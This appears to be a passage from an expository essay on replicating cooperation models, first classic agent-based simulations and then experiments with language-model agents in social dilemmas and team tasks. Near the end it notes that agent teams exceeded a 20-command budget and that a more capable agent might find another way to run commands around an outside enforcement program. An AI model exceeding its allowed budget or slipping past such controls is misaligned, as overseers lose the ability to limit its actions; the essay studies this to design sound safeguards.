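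Both things happen only if 5b is more than 9 and 3b is less than 6, so b must be between 1.8 and 2. If players don't play against themselves, every cooperator scores one point less and the range shrinks to between 8/5 and 5/3. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, explains that cooperators dominate below this range and defectors above it. The most famous patterns therefore come from a narrow range of payoffs in which neither side dominates.

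### Updating one player at a time

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reproduced one of Nowak and May's patterns on a 99 by 99 grid, starting with a single defector in the centre. They then changed the program so that at most one player updated at a time. Within about 100 generations, everyone was defecting. This happened whenever the starting arrangement contained at least one defector.

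The scores along a straight edge suggest why. When everyone updates together, a whole row of defectors switches at once and the edge stays straight. If one defector switches alone, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators and score 7.4, while the best-scoring cooperators nearby score 7. Those defectors keep defecting, and the new cooperator goes back to defecting if it updates before anything else changes. Nowak likewise notes that random updating disturbs straight boundaries and that irregular ones favour defectors.

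Huberman and Glance argued that social systems rarely have a clock that makes everyone act at once. They also considered whether simultaneous updating could represent delays in information. When players updated one at a time but used out-of-date scores, some cooperation returned, and longer delays produced more.

In *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994), Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied that their essential results also hold in continuous time, where players do not update together. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), they argued that one has to look at the whole range of payoffs, because cooperation persists for some of them when players update one at a time. Nowak's later book chapter gives an example with b = 1.59 and no self-play, in which a block of nine cooperators spreads through a population of defectors even though players update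 one at a time in random order.

Izquierdo and colleagues examined the dispute more broadly by changing several details of the model, first separately and then together. The score columns below compare a defector on a straight edge with the best-scoring cooperator next to it. For one-at-a-time updating, the scores are those just after a neighbouring defector has switched alone.

| Setting | Defector's score | Cooperator's score | Long-run cooperation |
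|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, b = 1.85 | 5.55 | 6 | About 32% |
| One player updates at a time | 7.40 | 7 | None |
| No games against oneself | 5.55 | 5 | None emerges |
| Two defectors get 0.1 each instead of 0 | 6.15 | 6 | None emerges |
| b = 1.3, all three changes and 5% noise | 5.60 | 6 | Over 50% |

In the third and fourth rows, a few clusters from the starting arrangement can survive, but a little noise (players sometimes choosing a strategy at random) removes them. In the original model, 4% noise cut cooperation to about 15%, and 5% cut it to about 3%, most of which came from the random choices themselves.

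At b = 1.85, cooperators on a straight boundary lead by only 0.45 points, so almost any change that helps defectors can reverse the result. At b = 1.3, the lead is large enough that cooperators keep it even when all the changes are made at once. Real boundaries are more irregular, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it matches the simulations well.

Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the setting they tested, but as Nowak and colleagues argued, it did not represent every setting. The original game used by Nowak and colleagues is also a borderline case, because a player facing a defector gets zero whether it cooperates or defects. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, it would get less by cooperating. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) finds that the order of updating matters mostly in one region of games, mainly Snowdrift games, and that this region includes the game Huberman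 and Glance used.

Simultaneous updating is sometimes a better choice than updating one at a time. Nowak points out that it represents generations that don't overlap, as in a species whose adults all die after breeding. Many real systems fall between these two extremes. Izquierdo and colleagues cite a finding from 1996 that cooperation disappears at the original setting if only about 15% of players fail to update with the rest. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) describes work by Grilo and Correia in which small changes in the degree of synchrony sometimes caused abrupt changes in cooperation. Anyone designing a network on this principle should therefore vary the timing as well as the payoffs, as Hales and Arteconi did when they ran SLACER under two update schemes.

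### Punishing those who fail to punish

Robert Axelrod's 1986 model is about norms that people enforce by punishing one another. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe its rules and their reconstruction of it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

There are 20 agents, each with two traits that take one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Boldness is an agent's willingness to defect, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. Whenever an agent has an opportunity to defect, the program draws a random chance of being seen, and the agent defects if its boldness is higher than that chance. For example, an agent with boldness 3/7 defects if the chance is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. Defecting earns the agent 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Each time a defector is punished, it loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

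After four rounds, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it have none, and the rest have one. Each trait consists of three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent reproduces.

Agents lose points when they punish, so those that leave it to others tend to do better. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, a rule about enforcing the norm. An agent that sees a defection and does nothing can itself be seen and punished, in which case it again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. An agent's vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment.

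Axelrod ran each version five times for 100 generations. The runs without metanorms ended in three quite different ways, while the norm became established in all five runs with metanorms. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. Axelrod's five runs without metanorms had given differing results, yet he drew the correct long-run conclusion from them. His five runs with metanorms agreed but were misleading because they were too short to show the eventual collapse, and more runs of the same length would only have made the misleading result look stronger.

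### Why the norm eventually collapses

Galan and Izquierdo analysed the model's long-run behaviour mathematically in two ways. First, they treated the model as a Markov chain. Each agent has one of 64 combinations of traits, so 20 agents have 64²⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁶. Mutation can turn any state into any other in a single generation, so the long-run share of time spent in each state is the same wherever the population starts. Favourable starting conditions can delay a collapse, but they can't change how common collapse is in the long run.

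There are far too many states to calculate these shares, so Galan and Izquierdo also analysed a simpler version in which the traits can take any value from 0 to 1. They looked for states in which no single mutant could do better than the others. With metanorms, there are two such states. In one, everyone is fully bold and nobody punishes. In the other, everyone is fully vengeful and boldness is 4/169, or about 0.024.

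The second figure comes from comparing one agent with its rivals. Suppose that everyone is fully vengeful and one agent has boldness x. It defects with probability x, which puts it 4 points ahead of each rival, because it gains 3 and the rival loses 1. The probability that it defects and a particular rival sees it is x²/2. With 19 rivals, punishment costs it an average of 171x²/2, while each rival spends an average of 2x²/2 on punishing it. Its average lead is therefore

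4x − 169x²/2,

which is highest at x = 4/169.

In Axelrod's program, the lowest boldness above zero is 1/7. An agent at that level falls about 1.15 points behind per round, so selection removes bold agents and defections almost stop. With nothing to punish, vengeful agents score the same as forgiving ones, so vengefulness can drift up or down by chance. If it is low when a bold mutant appears, defectors gain, punishers lose out and the norm collapses.

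This explains why some apparently small changes had large effects:

- Cutting the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.001 made the norm collapse much sooner. Mutations then occur only about once in eight generations, so vengefulness can drift further before a new defector puts it to the test.
- Dividing the metanorm's penalty and the cost of imposing it by ten removed the stable state with the norm in place, and the norm quickly collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo consider these payoffs more realistic. People may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting, but they rarely grumble as much at colleagues who fail to complain.
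- Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs.

The last result is surprising, but it fits the explanation. Boldness of 1/7 becomes advantageous when the population's vengefulness falls below about 0.36 with a reward of 3, but below about 0.92 with a reward of 10. With the higher reward, defections therefore reappear while most agents still punish, and agents who don't punish are soon punished for it. Galan and Izquierdo note that this depends on using one trait for both kinds of punishment. If agents could punish defectors without also punishing non-punishers, those who did so would probably do better, and the norm would be unlikely to last.

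Galan and Izquierdo also replaced the reproduction rule with three others that equally favour successful agents. All three involve more chance, so vengefulness drifts more widely and the norm is easier to lose. When randomly paired agents competed and the higher scorer reproduced, the norm collapsed quickly and was almost never in place in the long run.

Even Axelrod's own rule is ambiguous when every agent has the same score. The standard deviation is then zero, so every agent is both "at least one standard deviation" above the average and at least one below it. Galan and Izquierdo gave everyone two offspring in this case and removed half at random, but they warn that other choices can change the long-run results significantly. Such ties are common when the norm is in place, because nobody is defecting. An unstated rule for ties also made the tag-donation model hard to reproduce.

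Galan and Izquierdo argue that a generation in such an abstract model has no fixed length, so nobody can say whether 100 of them represent a long or short time. This is their answer to the objection that the long run doesn't matter because societies and computer networks may change completely before a million generations have passed. Galan and Izquierdo also distinguish between delaying a collapse and preventing one, and Axelrod's claim was about prevention. An engineer who needs the norm for a known number of generations could reasonably settle for delay. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) later studied collapse over long runs with computer networks in mind.

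### A result that survived rebuilding

Ross Hammond and Axelrod's model of ethnocentrism provides a contrast. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, and each agent has one of four colours. Separate traits determine whether an agent helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours, so free riding within a group is possible from the start. Each agent begins every time step with a 12% chance of reproducing. Giving help lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. Offspring need an empty site next to their parent, and every agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step.

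Uri Wilensky programmed a version of the model while listening to Axelrod give a talk about it in 2003. His version seemed to confirm the results, but on closer comparison it produced more cooperation than the original and fewer ethnocentric agents, which help only their own colour. Wilensky and Rand describe how they tracked down the differences.

Wilensky and Rand first suspected a difference in timing. In the original, agents gave help one after another, while in Wilensky's program each pair acted together. They proved that this made no difference, because the gains and losses add up to the same total in any order.

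They then found that a student comparing the programs had misread a variable's name and, instead of acts of cooperation, had counted agents that help everyone. Correcting the mistake made the match slightly worse.

Two differences in order did matter. Wilensky's agents reproduced before they interacted, so new immigrants had no chance to receive help first. This made the population smaller and the results more variable. The original also shuffled the order in which agents reproduced at each step, while Wilensky's program kept it fixed, so some agents always had the first chance to fill empty sites.

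| Average over 10 runs | Original | First rebuilding | Measures corrected | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 88.1% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| Cooperative actions | 74.2% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 74.7% |

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues proposed three standards of agreement in 1996, and whether the final version counts as a success depends on which one is applied. Wilensky and Rand chose the middle one, statistical similarity, which they call distributional equivalence. Identical numbers are hard to get, since even running the same program twice on the same machine doesn't always produce them.

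They achieved this on two of the three measures in the table, but the difference in cooperation remained statistically significant. They accepted that difference because the original claims were mainly about ethnocentrism. Someone relying on the model for conclusions about cooperation would have less reason to overlook it, though a gap of 2.6 percentage points may not matter much in practice.

The agreement on the other two measures is also less precise than it looks. Rand and Wilensky point out in *Verification and Validation through Replication* that nobody can prove two random models are distributionally equivalent; one can only fail to find a difference. With ten runs of each program, the data on ethnocentric agents are compatible with a true gap of almost 5 points.

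Still, every version produced a majority of ethnocentric agents and at least 74% cooperation. The order of events changed these figures by a few points, whereas on the grid it determined whether anyone cooperated at all. Wilensky and Rand compared only the published settings, so their work shows that the result holds in a new program but gives little evidence about other payoffs or mutation rates.

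### Which tests could have exposed the problems

| Model | Claim that survives | Test that exposes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tag donation | Compulsory help can sustain cooperation among agents with identical tags | Let agents refuse to help their own group |
| Grid | Clusters of neighbours can sustain cooperation if the temptation to defect is low enough | Update players one at a time |
| Metanorms | At Axelrod's settings, metanorms usually establish a norm within 100 generations, but it doesn't last | Run the same program for longer |

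Only Axelrod's original program could have exposed the problem without any change to its rules. Galan and Izquierdo stress that running a million generations was out of reach in 1986, and they do not present their work as a criticism of him. But weakening metapunishment or using a different reproduction rule would have required only small changes to the program, and each made the norm collapse much sooner.

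Nowak and May could not have learned that timing mattered by trying more starting arrangements, because every run used the same timing. Huberman and Glance easily reproduced the original pattern, and Galan and Izquierdo likewise got the original result at 100 generations. As with tags, a faithful copy confirmed what the program did, but the researchers had to go beyond copying to find out how far the conclusion held.

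We can't infer from these cases how often published cooperation results fail. Researchers are more likely to rebuild a model that is influential or looks suspicious, and more likely to write about the attempt if they find a problem.

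## Cooperation among language-model agents

The agents in earlier sections followed rules that fit in a few lines, such as copying whoever scored higher. Nobody has such a rule for a language model, whose behavior depends on its prompt and billions of learned parameters. The model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a donation in one run and a refusal in the next. Designers can still write exact rules for the agents' environment, such as who meets whom and the payoff for each choice.

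Two experiments from 2024 are the usual starting point. In GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they like and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 left grow back to 100. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents donate to one another, kept the richer half after each generation, and added new agents that adapted the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, but it did not become established in two of the five Claude runs.

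### What held up in later experiments

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran GovSim with eight of the original models, three times each. As in the original study, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake for all 12 months, and the other six models caught all the fish within two.

They also turned the lake into a shared house where agents remove trash, with the same underlying mathematics. Of the 11 models they tried in both versions, three saved the lake in every run and eight kept the house livable in every run. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original study blamed most failures on an inability to reason about long-term consequences. That can't be the whole explanation if models that fail at the lake succeed in the house. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, perhaps because people often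 share chores that way, so they may have done well without working out the long-term consequences.

Another group of experiments follows a protocol that Richard Willis and colleagues published in 2025. A language model describes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model translates them into code. In a simulated population of 12, higher-scoring agents tend to be copied until one attitude takes over. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied this protocol to four later models with three styles of prompt. The follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (2026), did the same for four models from Chinese laboratories. Both used 500 runs per condition.

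With equal numbers of each attitude at the start, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, but in only 6 of 12 in the second. This difference means little because, with the standard prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies nearly always cooperate with each other, so which of them takes over is largely a matter of chance. The second study's count also rose to 9 in a check that used a different model as translator.

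The share of aggressive takeovers is more informative. The finding that has held up best is that aggressive strategies won less than the third of runs they would win if payoffs made no difference. They won at most 27% in each of the 24 combinations, and at most 19% in each of the original study's six.

Cooperation among the agents depends on favourable conditions. When two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and every move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of runs with the first four models. Without selection, their starting share would give them 67%, so selection did little to help cooperation. The 500 runs reuse one batch of strategies for each model and prompt, so they don't show how much a second batch from the same model would differ.

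Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher-scoring users. When agents played in groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate. In one of the three games, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. Someone who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't single out free riders.

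Without any mechanism to support cooperation, current models mostly defect. *CoopEval* (2026) reports this for every modern model and social dilemma it tested, and the defection rate was usually 100%.

### A change of layout

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The prompt told every agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when this description was a paragraph of plain prose, but 23.0% of the time when it was a descriptive bullet list.

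Changing the format produced shifts of up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek. Changing how the prompt presented past moves had a smaller effect, at most 13.8 points.

GPT-5.2 agents were more sensitive to the switch from prose to bullets when they played each other. The switch changed their cooperation by 75 points, compared with an average of 27 against four fixed opponents. A plausible reason is that a slightly more suspicious agent provokes its partner to defect, which then justifies the suspicion. But for DeepSeek, the switch had a smaller effect when agents played each other than against fixed opponents.

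The layout of a prompt, such as its use of bullet points, is the same kind of detail as the missing tie rule in the tag-donation model. Few engineers would think to list it among a mechanism's parameters, but it can matter just as much. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same researchers argue that claims should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind them. By that standard, "GPT-5.2 agents cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma" is too strong.

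Some other details mattered less. Vallinder and Hughes saw the same broad pattern when they multiplied donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports similar results across different values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

### Right answers from broken mechanisms

Even when cooperation appears reliably, the intended mechanism may not be producing it. Vallinder and Hughes designed their experiment so that selection could spread successful strategies. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so donations might have risen without selection, just because new agents rewrote the strategies. They acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in its own experiment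 by adding a version without selection.

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, deliberately broke mechanisms to see whether the damage would show in the results. The agents shared a goal, so the study covers how teams handle information but not incentives to defect. Three agents supplied reports, a fourth combined them into a decision, and a fifth submitted it.

In one task, two independent reports supported the answer BETA, with a weight of 2 each. Two copies of a single news story supported DELTA, with a weight of 3 each. The team's admission rule counted copies once, which gave BETA a lead of 4 to 3. Han broke the rule so that both copies counted, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The team still answered BETA, because the agent combining the reports detected the copies and discounted one on its own.

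Han ran 72 tasks on each of four software frameworks, 288 runs in total, and broke one of four mechanisms in each run. Every run proceeded normally up to the step where the mechanism acts. Han then continued it from that point with the mechanism intact, broken and restored, so earlier differences between runs could not explain the outcome.

| Broken mechanism | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Delivering reports to the agent that needs them | 0 of 72 |
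| Deciding which reports to admit and how to count them | 43 of 72 |
| Keeping shared records up to date | 0 of 72 |
| Carrying out the decision | 0 of 72 |

The faults behind the three zeros made the right answer impossible to reach. Most of the 29 failures in the second row happened because the model reached its output limit. With a higher limit, 58 of the 72 answers were correct. In a separate work-allocation task, teams found the best allocation in 28 of 137 runs despite a broken mechanism.

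A right answer is weaker evidence that an admission rule works if something else could have produced it. Suppose we think the rule is equally likely to be working or broken. In Han's tests, teams with a working rule always answered correctly, and teams with a broken one did so 60% of the time. One right answer then raises our belief that the rule works from 0.5 to 1/1.6, or about 0.63. Using the results with the higher output limit, it rises only to 0.55. More right answers may add little evidence if the same agent keeps making up for the same fault.

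A language model identified the broken mechanism in 26% of runs when it read only the team's public outputs, and in 63% when it could also read the team's internal records. Han doesn't estimate how often such hidden faults occur in real systems.

A cooperation mechanism can be tested in a comparable way by weakening the part that is supposed to sustain cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes did this by cutting the information about a recipient's past from three steps to one. Cooperation then grew less with Claude and no longer emerged with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is better evidence that the information matters than further successful runs with all three steps would have been.

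### Rules that hold whatever the agents do

Some failures can be prevented without knowing how the agents will behave. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) studied teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a budget of 20 commands. The table gives the results of five runs of each version on one task.

| Version | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team can see how many commands it has used | 4 of 5 |
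| A program outside the agents refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| The program gives the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

Ordinary teams used 57 to 72 commands. Seeing the count lowered the median from 70 to 29, so it helped, but not enough.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often agents overspend. The true rate for teams that could see the count might be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The zeros don't depend on the sample size, because the program counts every command it accepts and stops accepting them at 20. Heng proves more generally that every accepted action is allowed if an outside program knows everything that determines whether an action is allowed, and checks each action against the current state as it carries it out. This is true for any model, and a worse model only has more actions refused and gets less done.

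The program still has to count the right thing. In Heng's first 27 runs, the program tracked an internal ledger while teams issued 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. One run in nine passed, with or without the program. A proof that the program enforced its rule would have been valid but useless, because the rule applied to the ledger and not to the commands teams issued.

Other repairs depend partly on the agents. In a set of 222 simulated customer-service episodes, Heng sometimes undid a change that the agent had already made, without notifying it. With ordinary checks, agents assumed the job was done and scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. When a program watched for the reversal and notified them, they averaged 1.00. Nothing forced the agent to redo the change after it was notified. The agent did so in all 15 episodes, but this is a test result for one model on three tasks.

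Enforcement can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, agents that each saw only part of a set of data produced hidden conflicts in 9 of 40 tasks. A check of the whole set removed the conflicts from all nine, but the agents deleted 47 links to do it, and average accuracy on a standard measure fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

A similar program could protect GovSim's lake by refusing any catch that would leave less than half of the fish present at the start of the month. The remaining fish would then double to at least the starting amount, which proves that the stock could never fall from one month to the next, whichever model the agents use.

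But it doesn't prove that the agents cooperate, because one of them might take the whole permitted catch before the others could fish. A program that only refuses actions also can't get anyone to donate. The designer could make donation compulsory, as in the tag-donation model, but then the agents' willingness to help no longer matters. Designers who want voluntary cooperation have to test how the agents behave. The tested range of behaviour can then serve as an assumption in a theorem about the population.

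### When the model changes

A guarantee like the one for the command budget holds for a new model as long as every command still goes through the program. A more capable agent might find another way to run commands, so the engineer has to check that condition again.

Claims about how the agents behave are less secure. Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison with the original study shows how often aggressive strategies took over with older and newer models under the standard prompt. The "chance" column shows how often they would take over if payoffs made no difference.

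| Starting population | Chance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 4% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| Equal shares, with noise | 33% | 15% | 24% | 16% | 14% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 67% | 36% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, with noise | 67% | 41% | 60% | 59% | 52% |

When the population was mostly aggressive, moving to the newer Claude model cut aggressive takeovers from 36% to 12% without noise but raised them from 41% to 60% with noise. An engineer who tested only without noise would have concluded that the upgrade was safer. Each column relies on a single batch of strategies per model, so some of the difference may be luck.

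Tests of an older model still support claims about that model. They are also a reason to expect the same result from a new model, especially if the result has already carried over to others. Aggressive strategies won less than a third of noiseless runs that started from equal shares with each of the ten models tested, so it's reasonable to expect the same of an eleventh. However, the models probably learned from much of the same text, so the ten results are not independent. GPT-5.2 produced 98% cooperation with one prompt layout, which is a much weaker reason to expect that rate from another model.

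The engineer should therefore include the exact model and prompt in the hypothesis and repeat the tests when either changes. The repeated tests should include some with parts of the mechanism switched off, because the old model may have masked a fault. In Han's example, the broken admission rule would cause wrong answers as soon as a new model failed to detect the copied story.

In an open network, people other than the operator choose many of the models. Curvo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agents emptied a simulated lake in the first month when they fished only with one another. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived all 12 months in every run. When one fished with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake lasted less than four months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo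 agents had never emptied it. Testing each model separately would not have predicted both results, so the operator also has to test mixtures.
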